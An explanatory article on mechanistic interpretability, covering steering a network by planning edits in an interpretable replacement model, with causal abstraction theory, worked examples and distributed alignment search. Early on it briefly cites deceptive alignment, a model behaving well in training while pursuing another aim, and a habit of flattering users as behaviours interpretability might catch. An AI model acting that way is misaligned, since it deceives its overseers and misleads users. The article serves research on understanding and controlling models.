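# Steering a neural network through an interpretable replacement model, and why interpreting and intervening should commute

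## How could a simpler model help people control a network they do not understand?

Steering through a replacement model is a proposed method for controlling a neural network that nobody fully understands, called the *target network*. The *replacement model*, which some authors call a proxy, is a simpler model that people can follow and that stands in for all or part of the target network. People use the replacement model to work out which change would produce the behaviour they want, then make the corresponding change in the target network. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them.

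### Billions of numbers without labels

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that determine those steps are called parameters. A training procedure sets them automatically, adjusting them little by little until the network does well on a large body of examples. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

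A language model, which is a network that has learned to continue text, has billions of parameters, none of them hidden from its developers. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the person with the computer can see the simulated neurons, the connections between them, and which neurons respond while the model answers a question. But the parameters have no labels, so a developer who wants to change one behaviour, such as a habit of flattering the user, cannot tell from the numbers alone which of them to alter. Testing a billion values one at a time would also be impractical, taking about 32 years at one second per trial, and many behaviours probably depend on several values at once.

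Developers change how models behave mostly by training them further and observing the results. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on interpretability, describes this as poking and prodding without any real understanding of why a given prod worked or failed. This may be enough for many purposes, but Barez and colleagues argue that it is not enough for safety, because methods that look only at behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.

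### Activations, interventions and features

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to its output. Unlike the parameters, they change from one input to the next. A language model computes long lists of activations for every piece of text it reads, at each of its layers (the successive stages of the computation).

An *intervention*, or edit, sets or shifts an activation while the network runs and leaves the rest of the network's rules unchanged. Techno-Science's *Forschende untersuchen das Gehirn einer KI und manipulieren ihre Antwort*, a news report on a preprint, gives a small example. A model was given the sum −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers left the text alone and replaced the model's internal representation of the 3 with its representation of an 8. The model then answered −34, as if it had read −2 + 8 × −4. The researchers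 tried 31 kinds of change on the model GPT-OSS, in arithmetic, logic, programming and language, and the answers changed as expected in 90.3% of cases on average. However, the tasks were well defined, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

To make such an edit, one has to know where the 3 is. For some years most researchers thought that neurons in language models, each a single unit with a single activation, did not generally stand for one concept each, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. So they looked for concepts in *directions* instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, with a set proportion of each. A network can hold many more directions than it has neurons if the directions overlap a little. A *feature* is a direction or a unit that researchers take to stand for one concept.

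Researchers now disagree about how hard single neurons are to interpret. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in 2026 that researchers had misread the early evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the claim and its reception, judges the work solid and important but in some ways overstated, and warns that a widely noted jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons is not a like-for-like comparison. If Cammarata is right, interpretable parts are easier to find than most people thought, but people would still need to know how changing one affects later parts of the network.

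The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the target network. Its first half, the encoder, turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list of feature values *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* by adding up one direction *d*ᵢ per feature, each multiplied by its value:

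*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* closely and for using few features at a time. People then look at the texts on which a feature has a high value and give it a name. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, this worked for models with billions of parameters.

*Steering* means intervening on a network to produce a desired behaviour. One way to steer with a sparse autoencoder is to clamp a feature, which means holding its value at a chosen number *c*. This adds (*c* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ to the target network's activations at that point. The part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged, and the network continues computing from the altered activations.

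### The plan in four steps

The pseudonymous author unruly abstractions sets out a more ambitious plan in the third post of "Which Circuit is it?", a 2026 series on the web forum LessWrong. Suppose somebody wants a large language model to act as if it were the Golden Gate Bridge. Some intervention on the model may well do this, and it could be as simple as adding a value to one node, but finding it among billions of numbers is hard.

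The first step is to build a replacement model, which stands in for the large model and has components that people understand. The replacement model in the post is ideal and imaginary.

The next step is to find the component that controls the behaviour. This is easy in the imagined case, because the components are readable and one of them has to do with acting like the bridge. In practice, it takes experiments, changing one component at a time and checking whether the behaviour changes.

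The third step is to plan the edit inside the replacement model. A person sets the component to a new value, runs the replacement model and looks at the result. Much of the plan's appeal comes from this step, because the person can follow why the edit works. They can also see, before changing the target network, whether the edit will disturb something else, such as the model's ability to answer a question about a different bridge.

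The last step is to *lift* the edit, which means finding a corresponding edit of the target network and applying it. This requires a translation between the two models. The post assumes one in its example and describes finding it as the hard part. The post also defines the translation of interventions from the target network to the replacement model, but steering requires the reverse, which may not be unique. If the replacement model's "bridge" variable corresponds to the sum of three activations, one can raise the variable by raising any of the three, or all of them a little. Each choice matches the plan equally well, but they may have quite different effects on the rest of the network.

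According to the post, "interpret then intervene" = "intervene then interpret" should hold for the plan to work. This condition predates the post and comes from a mathematical theory of how a simple causal model can summarise a complicated one.

The bridge example has a real but less complete counterpart. In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, then clamped that feature to a high value inside Claude. The model then described itself as the bridge. Anthropic did not plan this edit in a second model. A sparse autoencoder supplies readable variables for the activations at one place in the network, but it does not specify how those variables affect one another or anything later in the network. Learning what the clamp would do therefore required applying it and running Claude. The experiment is good evidence that an edit along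 a feature's direction can produce a striking change in behaviour, but it could not test whether two routes agree, because there was only one route.

The missing rules also matter for choosing an edit. Clamping a feature can have little effect even if the feature has a clear name. A short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior", and a dictionary for a single layer leaves those connections out. The team asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, so this one is only tentative evidence.

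### What can serve as a replacement model

A full replacement model has both readable variables and rules that connect them. Researchers have tried several kinds of replacement model, and they find them in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies. In "what-then-where", researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for places that might carry it out. In "where-then-what", they first isolate a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then try to work out what that part computes.

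Starting with the "what" naturally leads to a *human-written algorithm*. For adding 12 and 9, it might have one variable for the sum of the units, one for the carried 1 and one for the tens. The author can make the algorithm as readable as they like, but the target network may not add numbers this way, and the researcher has to find out which activations, if any, represent the carried 1.

A *subcircuit* is the part of the target network that remains after removing the nodes and connections a task doesn't need. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of a model's computation graph that executes a specific task. Lifting an edit from the subcircuit to the full network seems simple because the same node exists in both, though the node may not do the same job once its surroundings are removed.

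One can also keep the target network's overall structure and replace some of its blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder is a sparse component that learns to predict a block's output from its input, using a few active features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it reads, a transcoder models a step of the computation, so it can supply some of the rules that the dictionary lacks. Researchers can then connect features into a directed graph that explains how each feature and each output arose. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for this kind of analysis.

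The remaining kind is a *separately trained sparse network*. During training, researchers force most of its weights (the strengths of its connections) to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others and a person may be able to trace what it does. The sparse network has its own parameters, and its internals may not resemble those of the target network. To translate edits between the two, researchers train a *bridge*, a pair of maps that carries activations from the dense target network to the sparse one and back.

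### What the two models have to agree on

The requirement compares two ways of working out what an edit to the target network does on a given input. In the first, we edit the network, let it continue running, and read the resulting activations as values of the replacement model's variables. In the second, we read the unedited activations as values of those variables, make the matching edit in the replacement model, and let that model run. If both give the same values, interpreting and intervening *commute*. A replacement model that meets this requirement, or comes close, is *interventionally faithful*. Someone planning an edit uses the second way to predict the result of the first, so the prediction is wrong wherever the two differ.

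A replacement model has *observational faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the original network on the same inputs when neither is edited. This is much easier to check than whether the two respond the same way to edits. A replacement model is of little use without observational faithfulness, but having it does not settle how the model will respond to edits.

Suppose a target network has one activation that rises when a question is in French and another that rises when the reply should be in French, and it computes each separately from the text. The network uses the second activation to choose its reply language, while a replacement model uses the first. Because the two activations rise and fall together on ordinary questions, both models answer those questions the same way. To get English replies to French questions, someone turns off the first variable in the replacement model,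 and it switches to English. The lifted edit turns off the first activation in the target network, but the network still replies in French. Comparing the models on more ordinary questions would not have revealed the mistake.

Actual searches for explanations run into the same ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports tests on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and in all cases more than one candidate met the criteria. A February 2026 essay by Drori, which LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a narration, examines circuits made by pruning sparse networks, which means deleting parts until only a few remain. Pruning reached a low error even on a nonsense task, which suggests that it can produce a well-performing circuit whether or not the original network works that way. The pruned version could also lack attention patterns (records of which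 earlier words the model draws on) that mattered in the original.

Comparing outputs is also a coarse test. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word, but people often compare only the top choice. Two models can agree on that word while the rest of their probabilities differ widely. Edits can also put a network into states that no input would produce. For example, people often steer a network by holding a feature at several times its usual maximum. A replacement model may match the target network on all the text anyone has tried and still have learned nothing about how the network behaves in such states.

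## What does it mean for interpreting and intervening to commute?

We can describe a gas by the motion of every molecule or by its temperature and pressure, and the two descriptions should agree about what happens when we heat it. Steering through a replacement model depends on the same kind of agreement, which the theory of causal models defines precisely.

### Networks as causal models

A *structural causal model* has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention on a variable replaces its rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

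A neural network already has this form. Its variables are its activations, and the rule for each activation is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier ones. No activation in a single run depends on itself, so an input and an edit together give every activation exactly one value. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) developed the theory for interpretability, leaving out probability because the networks they consider are deterministic. They also point out that researchers can measure and change a network's variables with perfect precision, unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. This makes claims about how a network responds to edits unusually easy to test.

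The replacement model is another causal model, usually with far fewer variables. Two maps link the target network to it. The *state map* τ converts all of the target network's activations into values of the replacement model's variables. The *intervention map* ω converts an edit of the target network into the corresponding edit of the replacement model.

### The square

Write *T*(*i*) for all the values that the target network computes under an edit *i*, and *R*(*j*) for all the values that the replacement model computes under an edit *j*. The two models match exactly if

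τ(*T*(*i*)) = *R*(ω(*i*)) for every allowed edit *i*.

Geiger and colleagues treat giving the network an input as an edit, because it sets the network's input variables. The equation therefore covers different inputs as well as changes to the internals.

People usually draw the condition as a square, with an edit *i* of the target network at the lower left and a list of values for the replacement model's variables at the upper right. One path between them goes through the lower right corner, where we run the target network under *i* to get a list of activations, then translate those with τ. The other goes through the upper left corner, where we translate *i* with ω into the matching edit ω(*i*) of the replacement model, then run the replacement model under that edit. The square commutes if both paths give the same values, or, as *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024)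 puts it, if interventions and transformations commute.

The equation compares every variable of the replacement model, including the internal ones. Observational faithfulness is a special case. If *i* only supplies an input, and ω(*i*) supplies the corresponding input, the equation requires the two unedited models to agree.

The condition covers only a stated list of allowed edits, so two models may satisfy it for one list and fail it for a longer one. The researcher also chooses τ, and if that choice is unrestricted, the condition becomes too easy to satisfy.

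### A network with two paths

A small example shows how a sensible-looking edit can fail. The replacement model adds three numbers in two steps:

*S* = *a* + *b*
*Y* = *S* + *c*

The target network does the same sum in a more roundabout way:

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*
*h*₂ = 2(*a* + *b*)
*y* = 0.5*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + *c*

Substituting *h*₁ and *h*₂ into the last line gives *y* = *a* + *b* + *c*, so the two models have the same output on every input. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 3 and 5, then *S* is 4, *h*₁ is 4, *h*₂ is 8, and both outputs are 9.

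Suppose somebody wants the network to output 14 on this input. In the replacement model, setting *S* to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14. In the target network, *h*₁ always equals *S*, so they adopt a state map that reads *S* from *h*₁ and set *h*₁ to 9. The network then outputs 4.5 + 2 + 5 = 11.5.

The state map now gives *S* = 9, so anyone who checked only that value would believe the edit had worked. But the square does not commute at the output, where one path gives 11.5 and the other gives 14. This is because only half of the influence of *a* + *b* passes through *h*₁. The other half passes through *h*₂, which is still 8. Setting *h*₁ to 9 and *h*₂ to 18 gives an output of 14.

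There is a better state map for this network. The output depends on *h*₁ and *h*₂ only through the weighted sum 0.5*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂, so one can read *S* from that sum. No amount of watching the unedited network would favour either state map, because *h*₁ and the weighted sum are equal on every input. They come apart only under edits:

| Edit to the target network | Actual output *y* | *S* read from *h*₁ | Output this predicts | *S* read from the weighted sum | Output this predicts |
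|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| *h*₁ to 9 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| *h*₁ to 9, *h*₂ to 18 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| *h*₁ to 14, *h*₂ to 8 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 9 | 14 |
| *h*₁ to 18, *h*₂ to 0 | 14 | 18 | 23 | 9 | 14 |

With the weighted sum, the square commutes for every edit that sets both *h*₁ and *h*₂. Setting *h*₁ alone is still a problem, even though the numbers in the table agree, because the matching edit of *S* depends on the input. On this input, setting *h*₁ to 9 matches setting *S* to 6.5. If *a* and *b* are 2 and 4 instead, *h*₂ is 12 and the same edit matches setting *S* to 7.5. Since ω can't map this edit to a single edit of *S* that works on all inputs, we have to remove edits to *h*₁ alone from the list.

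### Adding one edit to another

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced this condition as *exact transformation*. Its models are probabilistic, so an edit produces a distribution over outcomes, and τ must map the detailed model's distribution to the simpler model's. The paper also requires ω to preserve the order of edits and to be *surjective*, meaning that every listed edit of the simpler model has at least one counterpart in the detailed one.

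One edit comes below another in the order if the second makes all the same settings and possibly more. For example, "set *h*₁ to 9" comes below "set *h*₁ to 9 and *h*₂ to 18". If ω preserves order, the matching edits in the replacement model are ordered the same way.

Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. In the detailed model, *X*₁ is always 1, *X*₂ varies, and *X*₃ is their sum plus some noise. The simpler model has a variable *Y*₁ for the sum *X*₁ + *X*₂ and another for *X*₃. Setting *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, so it matches setting *Y*₁ to 1. Setting both *X*₁ and *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 0, so it matches setting *Y*₁ to 0. Both pairs satisfy the equation. But after setting *X*₂ to 0 in the detailed model, one can also set *X*₁ to 0 and keep the first edit, while the matching step in the simpler model changes *Y*₁ from 1 to 0, which contradicts the first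 edit.

In another of their examples, *X*₂ is always the negative of *X*₁, so the sum is 0 even without an intervention. The equation therefore still holds if we pair "no edit" in the detailed model with "set *Y*₁ to 0" in the simpler one. Someone using the simpler model would then wrongly conclude that there had been an intervention.

An order-preserving ω excludes both cases. This matters for steering because people usually make several edits, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. The replacement model is a poor guide if each new edit may require undoing the previous one.

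### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues also worked out some situations in which a simpler model is exact. When one group of variables drives another through a linear rule, one can replace each group by its average if every variable in the driving group has the same total effect on the other group and edits always set a whole group at once. The two-path network shows why the equal-effects condition matters. Its output gives *h*₁ a weight of 0.5 and *h*₂ a weight of 0.25, so their weighted sum can serve as *S* but their plain average cannot.

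Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that the definition of an exact transformation was too permissive. If one allows no edits and considers only a single situation, two unrelated models each count as an exact transformation of the other. This would be like declaring two neural networks equivalent after comparing them on one prompt. To rule out this case, they require the models to agree whatever the probabilities of the different situations.

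Another of their objections is that Rubenstein and colleagues let the researcher choose ω separately from τ, which can hide a causal difference between two models. For example, *X*₂ might copy *X*₁ in one model and be independent of it in the other. The copying model might allow only edits that set *X*₁, and the independent model only edits that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these edits up, the results always match, even though *X*₁ affects *X*₂ only in the copying model.

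Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. To find an edit's match, they take every combination of values that contains the edit's settings, including combinations that no input would produce, and translate each with τ. If the results are all the combinations of the replacement model's values that contain a particular set of settings, and no others, those settings are the matching edit. Otherwise, the edit has no match.

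In the two-path network, with *S* read from the weighted sum, setting *h*₁ to 9 and *h*₂ to 18 fixes *S* at 9, so the matching edit is "set *S* to 9". Setting *h*₁ alone leaves *h*₂ free, and *S* could then be anything, so by this rule the match is "no edit". But the edit does change *S*, so the square does not commute. Beckers and Halpern describe the same difficulty with a falling object, where the detailed model has mass, velocity and height and the simple model has kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass alone changes both energies, though the rule pairs it with no edit. They avoid this by allowing only edits that set all three quantities together.

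The most restrictive notion in their sequence is *constructive abstraction*. The researcher sorts the variables of the detailed model into separate clusters, and each variable of the simpler model depends on only one cluster. An extra cluster may hold variables that the simpler model ignores. In the two-path network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ form the cluster for *S*, and each remaining variable is its own cluster. Sorting the variables this way is not enough to make the square commute. Reading *S* from *h*₁ alone also fits this clustering, but it gave the wrong prediction of 14.

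*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and says it is particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that it was nearly the same as *strong abstraction*, the next strictest notion in their sequence, which requires the square to commute over the largest list of edits that τ permits but does not require clusters. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are strong but not constructive, so the cluster requirement seems to exclude some strong abstractions.

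Features are often directions that share activations, so one cannot sort the activations into a separate cluster for each feature. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to handle this. They allow edits that turn an activation's old rule into a new one, as well as edits that replace the rule with a constant. One of their examples sets a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 4,728 to 9 gives 4,798 and leaves the other digits as the old rule computed them.

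An edit of this kind can behave as though the digit were itself a variable. Setting two different digits gives the same result in either order, and setting the same digit twice leaves only the later value. Geiger and colleagues show that any collection of edits with these two properties works like setting variables in some other description of the model. Adding a fixed amount to an activation, a common way to steer, lacks the second property because doing it twice shifts the activation twice. On any one input, however, it has the same effect as setting the activation to the shifted value.

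The most useful case for steering is what Geiger and colleagues call a *bijective translation*, a change of description that loses nothing, so that one can always translate back. For the two-path network, one can describe the pair *h*₁ and *h*₂ by two other numbers:

*S* = 0.5*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂
*D* = *h*₂ − 2*h*₁

*D* is 0 on every ordinary input. Solving for the original activations gives *h*₁ = *S* − 0.25*D* and *h*₂ = 2*S* + 0.5*D*. To set *S* to 9, we let the network compute *h*₁ and *h*₂, convert them to *S* and *D*, overwrite *S* with 9, keep *D* at 0, and convert back. This gives *h*₁ = 9 and *h*₂ = 18, the edit that worked. Geiger and colleagues prove that an edit constructed this way always makes the square commute. In their account of constructive abstraction, a simpler model drops some variables (here, *D*), merges others into one, and treats different values of the merged variable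 as the same.

### From the plan back to the network

A person who steers has to run ω backwards, and a planned edit may turn out to have no lift, exactly one, or many.

Beckers and Halpern's paper gives a clear example with no lift. The detailed model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white. The simpler model has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. Someone looking at the simpler model might plan to change only the upper count, but no edit of the pixels fixes one count while leaving the other free to take any value. One can only set both together. Similarly, a replacement model may show two features that share activations as separate controls when changing one in the target network always constrains the other.

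Requiring ω to be surjective ensures that every edit on the replacement model's list has a counterpart in the network. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* criticises this requirement as too narrow because it excludes the case where one system is part of a larger one. The criticism is fair for a general theory of how models relate, but in steering, dropping the requirement means that some of the edits a person plans will have no counterpart in the network.

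A bijective translation gives every edit exactly one lift, but the lift depends on what else is in the description. When we described the network by *S* and *D*, setting *S* to 9 meant keeping *D* at 0. We could equally well describe it by *S* and *h*₂. Setting *S* to 9 would then mean keeping *h*₂ at 8, which requires raising *h*₁ to 14. The output is 14 in both cases. The instruction "change this and leave everything else alone" is therefore ambiguous until we specify the other variables in the description.

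If the replacement model leaves out the other numbers, there are many lifts, since any pair with 0.5*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ = 9 is a lift. When the square commutes for all of them, they have identical effects on every variable in the replacement model, because they all match the same edit and the equation determines its result. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) applies a similar test to medical and social treatments, where one may merge several versions into one if they lead to the same outcome for every individual.

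Merging the versions is safe only for the outcomes we have included. Suppose the target network has another output, equal to *D*, that the replacement model omits but a later part of the network uses. Setting *h*₁ and *h*₂ to 9 and 18 leaves this output at 0. Setting them to 14 and 8 makes it −20, and setting them to 18 and 0 makes it −36. Someone who looked only at the replacement model would see no difference between these three settings.

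Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example with more serious consequences. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Researchers once treated the total as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients diets that raised or lowered it. Some studies found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. Two diets could raise the total by the same amount, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL, so "raise total cholesterol" had lifts with opposite effects. These lifts differed even in their effect on heart disease, which the simple model included, so the square did not commute.

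One way to deal with the ambiguity is to make the choice of lift part of the translation. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, still map measurements from the detailed model to the simple one, but they map interventions in the other direction. For each edit of the simple model, the researcher has to specify which edits of the detailed model carry it out and with what probabilities. The comparison then starts from a planned edit of the simple model. One path runs the simple model with that edit, and the other translates the edit into the detailed model, runs that, and translates the result back. Someone steering the network needs this comparison because it follows the steps they will take.

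*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses a similar distribution and explains it with a heated room. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could bring the room to an average of 70°F, but nobody means this by setting the thermostat, and a heater with a fan will almost certainly warm the room fairly evenly. Someone who knows how the heater works can therefore tell which lifts to expect. The person steering a neural network writes the lifting rule, so they can put all the probability on a single lift. They still have to pick a good one, and the replacement model cannot help them choose between lifts that differ only in what it omits.

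### When the two routes nearly agree

Exact agreement is rare for anything complicated. Beckers and colleagues say that high-level models in science are in general only approximate, and their main example is a simplified model of El Niño that predicts ocean temperatures well without getting them exactly right. To allow for this, one chooses a distance *d* between lists of values of the replacement model's variables and measures how far apart the two routes end. For an edit *i* on an input *u*, the error is

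*e*(*i*, *u*) = *d*( τ(*T*(*i*, *u*)), *R*(ω(*i*), *u*) )

where *T* and *R* now show the input separately, and the replacement model receives its own version of the same input. The distance can give some variables more weight than others. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice open because it depends on which mistakes the user cares about.

There are several ways to combine these errors into one figure. The strictest takes the largest error over all allowed edits and inputs, and the replacement model is an *α-approximate abstraction* if that error is at most α. When α is 0, this is exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages the error over inputs, weighted by their probability, and then takes the largest average over edits. For models with the same variables, they define another version that measures how often the error exceeds some serious level β, and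 they note that it extends to abstraction. If an edit has several lifts, one can average over those too. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) also uses the largest error over interventions as its overall error.

Errors can also build up when people simplify a network in stages. A researcher might replace parts of the network with sparse components and then summarise those components as a short algorithm. Rischel and Weichwald prove that, if error is measured with a suitable distance, the error of the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. If the steps have errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the short algorithm is within 0.3 of the original network.

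Not every measure has this property. Rischel and Weichwald describe a model in which two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. They remove the influence of one air conditioner and then that of the other, and compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between probability distributions. For one setting of the air conditioners, the two steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the original and final models differ by 1.52, which is more than the sum of the steps. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model in 0.01%. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how well one could tell from a sample which distribution it came from, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22 and the total is 0.37, which is less than their sum. People often compare language models with the Kullback–Leibler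 divergence, so a series of small divergences is weak evidence that the whole chain has a small error.

Beckers and colleagues caution that a model whose activations are all close to the target network's may still give quite different readings, because τ can magnify small differences. If a variable is 50 times some activation, an error of 0.1 in the activation becomes an error of 5 in the variable.

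Whether a replacement model looks safe for steering can depend on whether we measure its worst-case or average error. In the earlier example, where the state map reads *S* from *h*₁, if someone sets *h*₁ to a value *s*, the replacement model predicts an output of *s* + *c*, but the network gives 0.5*s* + 0.5(*a* + *b*) + *c*. The error is half the distance between *s* and the value *h*₁ would have had without the edit. The predictions are therefore almost perfect for tiny edits and get worse as the edits get stronger.

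Imagine a test with 100 edits on the input 1, 3, 5. In 99 of them, *h*₁ moves by at most 1 from its usual value of 4, so the error is at most 0.5. The remaining edit sets *h*₁ to 44 and has an error of 20. The average error is below 0.7, but someone who wants a large change in behaviour will choose the strong edit, so the average is a poor guide to the error they will get.

An average over all candidate edits also makes the replacement model look more reliable than it is in practice, because people choose edits that it predicts will work well. If they compare many candidates and take the most promising, they are more likely than chance to pick one whose effect the replacement model overestimates.

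But the worst-case error is meaningful only for a specified range of edits. In the two-path network, the error has no upper limit because one can always set *h*₁ to a larger number. The worst case may also come from an edit that nobody would make. Beckers and colleagues remark that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases at the detailed level, as the ideal gas law does when people apply it only to gases in equilibrium. For a large network, nobody can try every edit, so the worst error found in a search is only a lower bound on the true worst case.

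A reasonable compromise is to take the worst case over edits of the kind and strength one intends to use, and an average over inputs, because the person steering chooses the edit but users supply the inputs. This is close to the version Beckers and colleagues define for probabilistic models. If a rare failure would be serious, the share of inputs with an error above β is more informative than the average. If users may be looking for inputs that defeat the edit, one also needs the worst case over inputs.

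## How is a human-written algorithm matched to a network's activations?

A person who writes a short algorithm as the replacement model still needs a state map to connect it to the target network. They usually propose a map and test it by copying values from one run of the network into another.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An *interchange intervention* replaces an internal value computed on one input by the value computed on another. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a network small enough to check by hand. The task is to output True only if two inputs are both true. The algorithm copies the inputs into two variables, *A* and *B*, and outputs "*A* and *B*". The network writes true as 1 and false as 0, and computes

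*g*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
*g*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂
*o* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ − 1.8

Its answer is True if *o* is above 0, which is right for all four possible inputs.

Suppose we propose to read *A* from *g*₁. One test of this proposal goes as follows:

1. Choose a *base input*, such as (false, true). Both models output False.
2. Choose a *source input*, such as (true, true), run both models on it, and note that *A* is true and *g*₁ is 0.60.
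3. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but with *A* taken from the source. It now outputs True.
4. Run the network on the base input again, but with *g*₁ taken from the source. *g*₂ keeps its base value of 0.94, so *o* is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs False.
5. Compare the two outputs. They differ, so *g*₁ does not do the job of *A*.

*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the two models give the same output. It equals 1 minus the average error defined earlier, where the error is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. Unlike the full commuting square, IIA usually compares only the final outputs.

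The small network has four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, so there are 16 swaps of *g*₁. The two models agree on 15 of them, so the IIA is 94% even though the state map is wrong. The score is high because 12 of the 16 swaps leave the algorithm's output unchanged, and a network that ignored every swap would still score 75%. Only two swaps should turn False into True, and the network fails one of them, so someone who used this state map to turn False into True would succeed half the time.

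### Learning a rotation

The trouble with *g*₁ is that it mixes the two inputs, and so does *g*₂. In this network, the mixing is a rotation by 20 degrees, which we can undo:

*r*₁ = 0.94*g*₁ + 0.34*g*₂
*r*₂ = −0.34*g*₁ + 0.94*g*₂

Now *r*₁ equals the first input and *r*₂ equals the second. To repeat the test, we take *r*₁ = 1 from the source and *r*₂ = 1 from the base, then rotate back to get *g*₁ = 0.60 and *g*₂ = 1.28. The network outputs True, as the algorithm does. The two agree on all 16 swaps of *r*₁. The rotation loses no information, so it is a bijective translation of the kind described earlier.

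Nobody could find the right rotation by hand in a layer with thousands of activations. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers by small amounts in the direction that reduces an error.

The researcher picks a site in the network, such as one layer at one word of the text, and decides how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. For a base and a source with activations *a* and *a*′ at that site, DAS computes *Ra* and *Ra*′, where *R* is the current rotation. It replaces the variable's coordinates in *Ra* with those from *Ra*′, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The correct answer is the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and the error is large if the network gives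 that answer a low probability. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* to reduce this error. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, though researchers can also train the network itself to pass such tests.

DAS is a *supervised* method because the algorithm specifies what each swap should do. It also relies on the researcher to propose a site. To make this easier, *PLOT* (2026) matches the algorithm's variables to candidate sites in stages, narrowing down where to look. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching one collection of things to another with the least total mismatch.

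### Edits that the swaps leave out

Even a perfect IIA covers a limited set of edits, because every swap writes a value that some input produces. In the small network, *r*₁ is only ever 0 or 1. We can work out what happens if someone steers by pushing it further. In terms of the rotated coordinates, the network's output is

*o* = 1.28*r*₁ + 0.60*r*₂ − 1.8

If the second input is false, *r*₂ is 0, and the algorithm outputs False whatever the value of *A*. But if we set *r*₁ to 2, *o* is 0.76 and the network outputs True. Any value of *r*₁ above about 1.4 has this effect. The state map passes every possible swap, so testing swaps does not reveal this mismatch.

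Values within the usual range can be untested too. For example, no input sets *r*₁ to 0.5, and the algorithm has no "half true" value to compare it with.

### From a small network to seven billion parameters

In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, but (A, B, C, C) is False. They trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then compared it with an algorithm that has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second pair does.

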